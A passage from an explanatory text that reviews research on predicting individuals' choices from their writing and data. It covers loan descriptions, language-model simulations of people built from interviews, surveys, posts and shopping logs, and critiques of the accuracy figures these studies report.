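Testing a model on new people is a weak safeguard if they come from the same place and time as the people it was trained on. Netzer and colleagues tested their model on loans left out of its training, but those loans came from the same website, Prosper, and the same eighteen months. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) found that borrowers' descriptions also improved predictions of default on another American site, Lending Club. That is encouraging for the method, but the study used a new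 model trained on Lending Club's own loans, so it did not test whether the words that predicted default on Prosper would also do so there. Dorfleitner and colleagues (2016) found no meaningful link in German loan requests between default and spelling mistakes, length or a few sets of social and emotional words.

Even a simple measure can give different results depending on how researchers collect text. Thorstad and Wolff found an average horizon of 1.27 days in tweets sampled from all of Twitter, compared with 2.01 days among the people in their experiment on waiting. They suspect that the first sample contained more tweets by frequent users, who may write less about the distant future. A cut-off chosen for one sample would misclassify many people in the other.

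The choice of measure matters too. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Understanding the Psychological Impact of Different Grammaticalizations* describes research in which US counties whose residents used the future tense more often in tweets had lower rates of HIV. In the experiments on individuals, by contrast, the distance into the future mattered, but the frequency of references to it did not. The paper also notes that the program in the 2018 study recognised expressions of time such as dates, and did not directly measure future grammar such as "will". Two models meant to measure thinking about the future may therefore give different results for the same person.

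Writing habits also change over time. If borrowers learn that lenders distrust pleading, they can stop pleading without becoming any more likely to repay. Chatbots make this easy, because they can write the same calm, well-organised request for a desperate borrower as for a comfortable one. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* uses ChatGPT to rewrite old Prosper requests as borrowers might have done, and suggests that the effect on the market would depend partly on how lenders adapt. A model trained only on requests from 2007 can't account for how much easier it has since become to produce polished writing.

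Finally, the same words can mean different things in different groups. American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* warns that a phrase associated with default may also be more common in one ethnic group, so a lender who used it could face a charge of discrimination. Removing ethnicity from the data wouldn't solve this, because the phrase would substitute for it. Human readers have similar problems. The recruiters in the Facebook study rated white students about a third of a standard deviation more suitable than Black or Hispanic students. The University of Iowa (2021) reports that in later research, recruiters also gave lower ratings to applicants whose pages showed they were single.

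## Simulating a person from interviews and surveys

A model trained on Prosper loans can predict only repayment, and training it requires thousands of loans with known outcomes. A language model can simulate a person without such examples. Given a description of Dina, it can produce an answer to almost any question on her behalf, even one that nobody has asked before. Researchers have mostly built these descriptions from long interviews and survey answers. These sources have an advantage over posts because the researchers choose the topics and the person isn't answering in front of friends or colleagues.

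### How to build a person simulation

In the best-known study, Park and colleagues had people play games for real money. They first published it in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and revised it in November 2026 with a newer model and a stricter choice of questions. The 1,052 participants, all American adults, each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project, starting with the participant's life story and moving on to subjects such as family, work, money and politics. It also improvised about 80 follow-up questions per person. Participants spoke roughly 6,500 words on average.

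Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's lives and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how closely people matched their own earlier responses and treat that as the ceiling for a simulation's accuracy.

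To simulate one participant, a program puts the whole transcript into a prompt, adds up to four survey questions with their permitted answers, and instructs the language model to answer exactly as this person would. The model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised study) picks an answer to each question, and the researchers compare it with the participant's own. Suppose Dina told the interviewer that she moved her savings after a dispute with her bank. If a survey question asks how much confidence she has in banks, the model will probably choose a low answer. It combines her words with what it learned about people in general from its original training, without any training on Dina herself.

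To find out what the transcript contributes, Park's group asked the model the same questions but replaced the transcript with other descriptions. One gave only the participant's age, gender, race, party and political ideology. Another was a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. A third contained their survey answers, except the ones the model had to predict. For personality questions, the researchers withheld all answers about the same trait.

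Fine-tuning goes further than prompting by adjusting the model's internal weights. Researchers train the model on many examples that each pair a description of a person and a question with that person's real answer, so that its predictions come closer to such answers. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download and modify.

### Interviews compared with demographics

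The personality errors in this table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information in the prompt | Exact matches on the General Social Survey | Average error on personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 35.2% | 0.95 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 |
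| Participants' own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 |

Adding an interview to demographics raised the model's accuracy by nine percentage points. Adding survey answers as well closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic simulation and the consistency of people's own answers. The personality results are also good evidence that the simulation captured information about individuals. Predicting the average trait score for everyone gives an error of 0.65, which the model clearly beat with interview and survey answers together but did not beat with demographics.

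The self-description is the closest thing in the study to a public profile, and it was about as useful as the five demographic facts. Park's group gives the example of a 20-year-old from New York who mentions a close family, kind friends, sport, travel and new restaurants. That description contains little about the death penalty or spending on schools.

The simulations in the 2024 version got about 69% of answers right. Participants themselves repeated 81% of their answers two weeks later, and Park's group divided 69 by 81 to get 85%, the figure that became famous and that many readers mistook for the raw accuracy. By the same calculation, the demographic simulation scored 71%. In the revised study the combined simulation reaches 92%, but random answers would score 44%. The main text of the revision gives the raw accuracy next to participants' own consistency, which is much easier to interpret.

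To examine why interviews help, the researchers had a language model search the transcripts of 200 participants for the answer to every scored question. It found the answer stated outright for 10.5% of questions and could reasonably infer it for another 31%. For example, a participant who says "I usually vote in every election" very probably voted in 2016, and one who has lived on disability payments for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The model could find or infer the answers to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. When it could do neither, the simulation based on interviews was still five points more accurate than the one based on demographics.

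How participants spoke seems to have mattered little. When the researchers replaced each transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they randomly deleted four-fifths of the transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from things people disclose early and often, such as their work, health and politics, rather than from the subtle habits of language that researchers have looked for in tweets.

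### Choices with real money

Before playing the economic games, participants learned that one of the five, chosen at random, would determine their bonus.

| Game | The participant's choice | Error from demographics | Error from interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $5 to give another participant | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Trust, first player | How much of $3 to send to someone who receives three times as much | 0.31 | 0.33 |
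| Trust, second player | How much of the tripled sum to send back | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Public goods | How much of $4 to pay into a pool, which doubles and then goes in equal shares to four players | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate with another player | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The errors are fractions of the largest possible error, so an error of 0.33 in the public goods game means the prediction missed by about $1.30 on average.

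The model's average error over the five games was between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever description it received. Predicting each game's sample average for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

The fine-tuned model had a lower error of 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. This is possible because guessing the most common answer for everyone can give a lower absolute error than guessing the average. Suppose 70 of 100 people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and we score cooperating as 1 and not cooperating as 0. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 1 for everyone gives 0.30.

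There is some evidence that interviews help to rank people. Within each game, the interview simulation was better than the demographic one at predicting which participants gave or contributed more, though it was less accurate than participants' own choices on another occasion. Among 200 participants whom the researchers examined more closely, choices in the same game correlated only 0.44 between occasions, so even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.66.

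Park and colleagues attribute the poor results to hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated people to choose closer to the earnings-maximizing option than real people do. In the public goods game, each dollar Dina contributes is doubled and split equally among the four players, so she gets back 50 cents and loses the other 50, whatever the others do. If all four contribute their $4, each leaves with $8, but a player who keeps hers while the other three contribute everything leaves with $10. Many people contribute anyway, but the simulated players tended to keep too much.

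Besides hyper-rationality, the researchers measured seven other distortions, such as answers that varied too little between people or matched political ideology too closely. On these seven, interviews and survey answers together closed between 46% and 64% of the gap between the demographic simulation and the human data, but they closed none of the gap in hyper-rationality. Fine-tuning replaced hyper-rationality with the opposite error, so the simulated players contributed too much.

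Park's group suggests that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which the prospect of a good reputation increased generosity more among relatively self-interested people than among others. Suppose Ben and Dina both describe themselves as generous, but Ben gives mainly when somebody will know about it. Their interview transcripts could look alike even though they would give differently in private. The researchers propose asking people to divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, or adding records of people's past behaviour, but have not yet tested either.

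Two other details suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The transcripts contained little information relevant to the games. None stated how the participant would play, and a language model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Fine-tuning also turned selfish simulated players into overgenerous ones, so part of the distortion probably comes from the model's assumptions about how people play. More detailed information about one person may not correct those assumptions.

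### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested simulations on a much wider range of questions. They started from Twin-2K-500, Olivier Toubia and colleagues' public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Each participant had spent about two and a half hours answering them over four sessions. More than half the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, common errors of judgement and reactions to prices.

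Peng's group invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part. For each participant, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers compared the people with their simulations on 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
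|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's predictions were no more accurate with hundreds of a person's answers than with 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The full profile did help the model rank people better, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the variance.

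The researchers tested whether other models could use the same profiles more effectively, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers. The highest correlation was 0.23, from the original GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. They also gave the profiles to XGBoost, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees, and trained it separately for each outcome on the real answers of up to 650 participants. Its correlation with other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the profiles contain rather little information about most of these outcomes, even though they draw on decades of research into what to ask.

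Peng's group also described five ways the simulations distorted people's answers. The first is insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no information about anyone (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252). They were closest to the answers the model gave from demographics alone (0.132), which the researchers call stereotyping. These comparisons make the simulations look slightly worse than they are, because human answers contain noise that no model could match, while two sets of answers from one model share its tendencies.

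The third distortion is representation bias, in which accuracy differs between groups. The simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Moderate people may be easier to simulate because predictions near the middle of the scale are close to their real answers. The researchers also found ideological biases. The simulated people were more likely than the real ones to believe that others can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. Correlations were lower on questions where one answer was clearly more respectable, and the simulations seemed to favour that answer. A model asked to imitate Dina may therefore make her views look more respectable, in addition to anything she has done to make them look that way herself.

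The last distortion is hyper-rationality, a term that Peng's group uses more broadly than Park's. The simulated people in Peng's study tended to have perfect knowledge where real people did not, for example about fees and surcharges. They also failed to show some well-known quirks of human choice, such as finding an option more attractive when a slightly worse version is offered beside it. Making an option the default swayed them in a famous older experiment, which the model's training data probably described, but not in a new one. Success on a classic experiment is therefore weak evidence that a simulation would predict a choice in a new situation.

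### How much of the individual is missing

People's answers were fairly stable, which makes a correlation of 0.20 more disappointing than it would be if they were mostly noise. Ahn and colleagues could check this because Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean, 61.2% was stable and the rest was noise. Person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 percentage points of the stable variance, and general tendencies for only 6.4.

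GPT-4.1-mini simulated the participants from their other answers and recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the simulation missed most of what could be predicted about each person. In all four datasets that Ahn's group examined, predicting each item's mean for everyone was also more accurate than the language model, by one to three points out of 100.

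The failure was uneven. The model recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 other questions, even though people's answers to those were almost as stable. The profiles included party, ideology and religion, which bear on policy views but not, for instance, on whether someone would buy a certain brand of juice.

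Missing information is only part of the problem, because the records contained useful information that the language model did not use. Ahn's group also used ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to predict people's deviations from the item mean using the same records. It explained 15% of the variance in the Twin-2K-500 answers, compared with 5% for the language model, and 9% compared with 4% in the 19 newer studies. The comparison favors the regression, which could learn from other participants' answers to each question. Even 15% is far below the 61% that a perfect predictor could explain.

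So far, fine-tuning has mostly made models' answers more varied, though it might still teach a model to use the records better. When Peng's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which makes a simulated population look much more realistic. But its predictions of individuals became worse, and the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance. For a model that Toubia's group had fine-tuned, the signal fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

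In another dataset, fine-tuning improved predictions only for the experiments used in training. Researchers trained a model on participants' answers in 170 social science experiments and held out 40 others. The model explained 7.6% of the variance in people's deviations on the experiments it was trained on, but only 0.7% on the 40 new ones. An ordinary small model without this training explained 1.8% on the new ones.

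### Where the studies differ

Park's results look much better than Peng's, and the two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Park and colleagues, revised | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the person | Two-hour interview, survey answers or both | Answers to more than 500 survey questions |
| Questions to predict | Established survey and personality questions, economic games | Questions from 19 new studies |
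| Main model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Main measures | Exact matches, and correlations across questions for each person | Closeness of answers, and correlations across people for each question |

The disagreement comes partly from the use of different measures. Park's group reports a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real personality traits, far above 0.20. But this correlation is calculated within each person, so a model can score well by predicting the typical profile, and a model given five demographic facts already reaches 0.73. The results also differ on a measure both groups used, the average distance between predictions and answers. In Park's personality data, rich information reduced this distance by more than a quarter compared with demographics, while in Peng's studies it made almost no difference.

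The model doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Park's group ran its simulations with both GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by about four points for both the interview-based and demographic simulations, so interviews had a nine-point advantage with either model. Survey answers alone worked as well as interviews in Park's study.

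The remaining explanation is how closely the information relates to the questions. Participants in Park's study talked about their politics, work and families, and then answered survey questions about the same topics. Peng's participants took personality tests, and then reacted to news articles and job advertisements. The results from Park's games and Ahn's policy questions fit this explanation, because rich information helped where it was relevant and did little elsewhere.

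Peng and colleagues objected that nobody could judge the 2024 result without knowing how much of the test the interviews had already covered. In response, Park's group compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. This lowered the accuracy of the interview simulation from 72.4% to 69.4%. Academics can now apply for access to the participants' survey answers, but not to the interview transcripts. Independent checks matter because three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

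Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* that an interview and the questions used to test it can still share subjects after duplicates are removed. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Interviewing Dina about politics is a sensible way to learn her view of gun laws, but the result doesn't show how well the interview would predict her choice of holiday. Park's group similarly notes that an interview about fashion would not be worth the cost if the task concerned exercise.

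The revision addresses other criticisms more fully. Park's group repeated the test for insufficient individuation and found that their demographic simulation failed it in the same way as Peng's. The demographic simulation agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular on 75% of answers and with the actual person on only 61%. When the simulation used interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the simulation of nobody in particular on 64% and with the person on 73%. This combined simulation was also closer to the person than to the demographic stereotype, and the gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. The distortions Peng found, except for hyper-rationality, are therefore not inevitable when the simulation has relevant information.

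It is less clear how Park's simulations would score on the measure Ahn's group proposed. Ahn's group used four datasets, none of them from Park's study, so the figure of a tenth may be too low for interviews about closely related subjects.

### Choosing the relevant evidence

If relevance matters more than quantity, a simulation might do better with a few well-chosen facts about a person than with everything that person has told researchers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested this on 40 questions from Twin-2K-500, each of which asked whether the participant would buy a product at the price shown.

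Their program first had a language model read the purchase questions, without the answers, and propose six characteristics that might affect such decisions. For each of 20 participants, it searched the other survey answers for evidence of each characteristic. It kept a characteristic only if adding this evidence improved predictions for 20 of the products. It kept two, restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands over common ones, which together drew on only seven survey questions. The program also wrote a rule for when to use each characteristic. For example, a preference for distinctive brands would affect a prediction only if the product was clearly mainstream or clearly distinctive.

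The researchers then tested the method on 30 other people and the remaining 20 products. With the complete survey transcript, the model correctly predicted 57.3% of the answers in one round of the survey and 55.8% when participants answered again later. With the seven relevant answers and the rule, it correctly predicted 62.3% and 62.6%. Larger models with the full transcript were not detectably better than the small model with the selected evidence. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, the purchases were hypothetical, and random guessing would be right half the time. Participants gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases.

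Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in a larger study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used a panel of Dutch households that answer surveys year after year, and predicted people's later answers from those they gave before 2023, for samples of 500. One version of the simulation used embeddings to find the earlier questions closest in meaning to the new one, and included the person's answers to them.

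Given only background facts about a person, Google's Gemini 3 Flash exactly matched 51.5% of their answers on the panel's regular surveys. A written summary of the person's earlier answers raised this to 52.8%, and adding the most closely related answers raised it slightly further, to 53.4%. Choosing those answers by shared words instead of meaning worked about equally well, at 53.6%. The simulations were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for respondents with common patterns of answers. They were least accurate for unusual people, whom the average answer also describes badly.

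Deng, Liu and colleagues tested whether follow-up questions in an interview make simulations of a person more accurate. They interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked some of them follow-up questions, while others answered a fixed list. The researchers then simulated how each person would respond to a manufacturer's real mailers, commercials and marketing claims. Both kinds of interview led to better predictions than demographics did, but the follow-up questions brought no further improvement, even though they drew out longer and deeper answers.

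Participants and simulations also explained their responses. The simulations tended to reason deliberately about advertisements that the person had reacted to quickly and intuitively, perhaps another form of hyper-rationality. Predictions also went wrong when a question was far outside what the interview had covered. Adding the person's own response to a single similar task improved the predicted ratings. For a new kind of decision, a personal agent might therefore learn more from seeing Dina make one comparable choice than from interviewing her for another hour.

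## Simulating a person from posts, reviews and activity logs

Few people will sit through a two-hour interview to be simulated. But many people have already written hundreds of posts and reviews, and the websites they use log what they click and buy. This material costs little to collect and can cover years of a person's life. However, it wasn't collected to answer a particular question, so a researcher studying retirement saving may find many posts about dogs and none about pensions.

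Most researchers who simulate people from posts, reviews and activity logs test whether a model can predict more text or reactions to text, such as replies and likes. Others test predictions of opinions, and only a few test predictions of purchases.

### Posts and reactions

Predictions of what a person will write are convenient to test because the person's history contains the right answers. Researchers hide the latest part of the history, have a model write what comes next, and compare its text with what the person wrote. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) applies this method to replies on X, comparing the language of generated and real replies.

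Predicting Dina's words is a different task from predicting her choices. Suppose her next post is "Come and meet Biscuit on Saturday!" She announces most of the shelter's open days, so a model given her earlier posts might produce something very similar without being able to predict whether she will be there herself. Another model might correctly predict that she will spend Saturday at the shelter but score badly on matching her post because it named a different dog.

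In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could predict both what social media users do and what they write. They collected 5.57 million posts, comments, likes and reposts by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, or about 950 per person. A language model turned each user's history into 41 descriptors, such as personality traits, values and online habits. To predict what a user did in a real discussion thread, a program added to these descriptors the five past actions that best matched the thread's wording. The model then predicted which post or comment the user would respond to, whether they would comment, like or repost, and what any comment would say.

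The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 of the users and used the rest for validation and testing.

| Model | Chose the right post or comment | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, without this training | 47.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without this training | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with this training | 65.3% | 71.4% |

Training clearly helped, but the test includes only moments when the user did something. People scroll past most of what they see, and the logs don't record what they ignore. The model can therefore predict what Dina would do if she responded to a thread, but not whether she would respond. The main comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common action.

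Information about the individual seems to have helped more with the choice of post than with the choice of action. In a smaller version of the model, removing the general psychological descriptors lowered accuracy by about three points for the post and one for the action. Removing the descriptors of online habits lowered it by about four points and one point, respectively.

Bojic (2026) and five co-authors showed 56 real social media posts to each of 1,511 people in Serbia, who could like, dislike, comment, share or do nothing. The researchers then described each person to 27 language models at three levels of detail and asked the models to predict the reactions. The descriptions came from a survey on topics such as age, region, politics and trust in institutions, so the study doesn't show whether models can predict people's reactions from their own posts.

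The researchers compared the language models with a much simpler text classifier. It learns from real reactions which words go with a like, and weights words much as Netzer and colleagues did with loan requests. According to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, the project's interactive summary, the classifier was better than the best language model at predicting whether a particular person would like a post it had not seen. It scored 0.064 higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no answers.

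The classifier had the advantage of learning from real reactions, while the language models had only their instructions. They still beat a baseline that used demographics without the text, so they got some useful information from the posts. More detailed descriptions of the person barely helped. The language models were also less accurate on posts with a negative framing (54.8%) than on those with a positive framing (67.9%), which makes them less useful for predicting what Dina would object to.

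### Opinions

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, used the votes of 5,775 members of Debate.org, a website where users sided with one participant or the other in debates on anything from euthanasia to chess. The researchers sorted each member's votes chronologically, gave nine small language models the earliest 80% (about 16 votes per person on average), and asked them to predict the rest. They removed earlier votes that were nearly identical to a question in the test.

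They scored the predictions with macro F1. For each of the two answers, "agree" and "disagree", precision is the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. The score for one answer is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the average of the two. If members agree half the time, guessing at random scores about 50, while always predicting "agree" scores only 33.

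| Information about the member | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Demographics and past stances both helped, but not much. The best model reached 63.5 with both. Demographics were about as useful as past stances for politics and religion, which is less surprising given that the demographics included members' stated political and religious ideology. Past stances helped more for subjects such as sport, cars and travel. Someone's age and income don't help much in predicting whether they think bishops are worth more than knights, but their other opinions about games might.

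In all these tests, the correct answer was another opinion that the member expressed on the same site, not something the member did elsewhere.

In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) simulated 25 chief executives in the drug industry. One version of the simulations used only public material, including interviews, news articles and the executives' messages in annual reports. Its answers to a questionnaire about moral values showed little consistent relationship with moral scores that a separate program had calculated from the same texts. Another version had those scores in its prompt, along with demographic facts. Its answers correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 on four of five moral dimensions, which shows mainly that the model could follow a description. The researchers later compared simulations of 181 executives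 with ordinary people from an earlier experiment, so they never tested the simulations against the executives' own decisions.

### The Amazon customers and the 86% figure

Purchases are a more relevant test for a personal agent because people spend their own money on them. Li, Wei and Wang (2025) reported in *Predicting Behaviors with Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Digital Twins of Consumers* that their simulations predicted purchases with 86% accuracy. They started with Amazon reviews from 54.5 million accounts and kept only customers who had written at least 400 reviews and had reviewed something other than books and Kindle products. This left 304 people, about one account in 180,000.

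For each customer, the researchers set aside the 50 most recent reviews and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model on the earlier ones. This took about half an hour and cost 13 cents per person. They then showed the model 100 products and asked whether the customer would buy each one. A search program supplied details such as the product's price, category and reviews by other people.

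Fifty of the 100 products came from the reviews that had been set aside, and the other 50 were chosen at random from products not in the customer's history. A predictor that always outputs yes, or always outputs no, therefore scores 50%.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of purchased products it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 50.0% | 0% |
| Model without training on the customer | 54.1% | 8.5% |
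| The same, with product information | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Model trained on the customer, with product information | 85.9% | 74.5% |

The trained model did far better than a constant answer, but random alternatives make the task easy. Dina's last 50 purchases might include dog food, leads and a book on training puppies. The random products might include a part for a car she doesn't own and a case for a phone she doesn't have. Anyone who knows that she has a dog could sort many of these products correctly.

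The prompt also named the categories in which the customer often shopped, and these customers had reviewed products in fewer than four categories on average. Consider a rule that predicts a purchase whenever a product belongs to one of the customer's usual categories. Its accuracy would be

(share of purchases inside the usual categories + share of random products outside them) ÷ 2

If the shares were 90% and 80%, for example, the rule would score 85%. Li and colleagues did not report how such a rule scores on their data, so we can't tell how much of the 86% reflects anything more specific than the customer's favourite departments. We can't tell from the untrained models either, because they output "no" almost every time.

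The even split between purchases and other products also makes the model look more accurate than it would be in real shopping. The published figures imply that it wrongly predicted a purchase for about 2.7% of the random products. Suppose Dina comes across 1,000 products and buys ten. At the same rates, the model would correctly predict seven or eight of her ten purchases and wrongly predict that she would buy about 27 of the other 990 products. She would have bought only about 22% of the products it predicted, compared with 96% in the test. The true figure would probably be lower still, because the products Dina comes across while shopping resemble her purchases more closely than random ones do.

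Most people have also written far fewer than 400 reviews. When the researchers repeated the test with customers who had written 50 to 100, accuracy was 55%, barely better than always giving the same answer. It rose to 83% for customers who had written 301 to 400.

The trained models also wrote reviews, which had an average similarity to the customers' real reviews of 0.94 on a measure based on individual words and 0.65 on a stricter one that accounts for context. But two different people's reviews of the same sweater might also be very similar. Without scores for such pairs to compare against, these results don't show that a model captured how a particular customer writes.

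### Shopping one click at a time

A harder test would use products that a person looked at and rejected. The *OPERA* dataset (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows something close to this. It covers 692 Amazon shopping sessions by 51 people, who installed a browser extension and shopped as usual for four weeks. The extension logged their clicks, searches and the pages they saw, and occasionally prompted them to explain what they had just done. Participants also completed a survey about their personality and shopping habits, and could take part in a 20-minute interview.

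The researchers gave four language models the earlier actions in a session, the pages, any stated reasons and the person's profile. The models had to predict the next action exactly, including the right button or the precise words of a search. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, at about 22%, while the others scored between 8% and 16%. These scores are better than they sound, because a shopping page can contain dozens of things to click. The profile did not help. GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time with it and 22.1% without it.

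The researchers also had the models predict whether each session would end in a purchase or with the person leaving. GPT-4.1 scored 58 out of 100 on a version of F1 without the profile and 48 with it. With the profile already removed, taking out the stated reasons too lowered the score from 58 to 51, even though people had given reasons for fewer than 4% of the actions in the cleaned data. Knowing why Dina clicked on something a minute ago may therefore be more useful than knowing her personality. The evidence for this is weak, because the other three models gained little or nothing from the reasons.

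The models were especially bad at predicting that people would leave without buying. Of the 40 times this happened in the test, GPT-4.1 predicted five, DeepSeek-R1 one, and Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 none. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Even here, the researchers inferred purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". To protect participants' privacy, the extension did not record checkout details, so the purchase counts may include people who changed their minds on the next page.

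### Models trained on human data

The models in the shopping test had no special training in predicting shoppers. In 2026 several groups tried to improve predictions by training models on large collections of human data.

*Vela* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, describes a model trained on the activity of 100,000 users of a large social media platform. The logs covered views, searches, purchases, posts, follows and dislikes. The researchers showed the model the earlier part of a user's log and asked questions about the later part, such as which products the user would buy. They also asked it to explain a later action or to summarize the user's interests.

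Training raised the score on 982 similar tasks about new users from 51.5 to 63.0. That score mixes predictions with explanations and summaries, which another language model graded. In a separate test, models ranked products by how likely a person was to buy them, and the share of actual purchases in the top 20 rose only from 43.8% to 44.0%. By contrast, scores for writing user profiles and for writing searches to find suitable advertisements each rose by more than ten points.

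Larger models did not do much better on the purchases. All the models in that test scored between about 42% and 46%, including one with 80 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This may be because the logs contain little further information about what people will buy next, in which case better models alone would not help much.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and the results of social science experiments. It predicted what they call individual behaviour with an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general models. But 23 of the 29 test datasets were questionnaire answers, including how justifiable people thought it was to cheat on their taxes. In five more, the model predicted labels or answers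 attached to someone's writing, such as a mental health condition.

The last dataset came from blogs. A language model extracted statements about each blogger's habits and interests, and Chiron used some of these statements to predict others. If a blogger claims to go running every weekend, then "goes running" counts as the correct answer, even if the claim is false. Chiron's results are evidence that training can improve predictions of what people say about themselves, but they don't measure how well the model predicts logged behaviour.

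Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested how well a language model predicts which headlines people click, before and after training on real clicks. They used experiments by Upworthy, a news website that had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Each test question paired two headlines with clearly different click rates, and the model had to pick the one with the higher rate. When asked which headline a reader would click, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 53.7% of the time, little better than a coin toss. After training on clicks from earlier experiments, its accuracy rose to 86.5%.

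Neither a larger model nor better prompting closed the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.1% when prompted, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training on clicks. The Upworthy data contain no information about individual readers, so the trained model learned what appealed to the site's audience in general. That would help an editor choose a headline but wouldn't predict whether Dina would click on it.

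The researchers also used other datasets, two of which included individual histories.

| Prediction | Larger model, asked | Smaller model, trained on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| News story a reader clicks, without the reader's history | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News story a reader clicks, with the reader's history | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Viewing time for short videos, without the viewer's history | 53.5% | 55.9% |
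| Viewing time for short videos, with the viewer's history | 59.4% | 56.1% |

Random guessing would pick a story the reader clicked about 22% of the time. Including a reader's past clicks improved the predictions by more than nine points, whether the researchers prompted a model or trained one, and the two approaches performed almost equally well on a further 3,000 cases. Knowing what a person had clicked before mattered more than how the researchers had prepared the model. Predictions of viewing time stayed fairly close to chance, presumably because a video's title contains little information about how long someone will watch it.

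### Why text is better at teaching talk than action

A language model's original training helps explain why asking it about behaviour often works badly. The model reads an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights to make the actual next words as probable as possible. For each passage, it minimizes

loss = −log p(next words given the preceding words)

This teaches the model what people write, including what they write about their actions. Suppose that 30 of 100 followers give to the shelter, and 18 of them post about it. Of the 70 who don't give, seven post that they decided against it. A model that learns about giving only from these 25 posts sees 18 gifts, or 72%. If it assigns a gift the probability p, its average loss is

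−0.72 × log(p) − 0.28 × log(1 − p)

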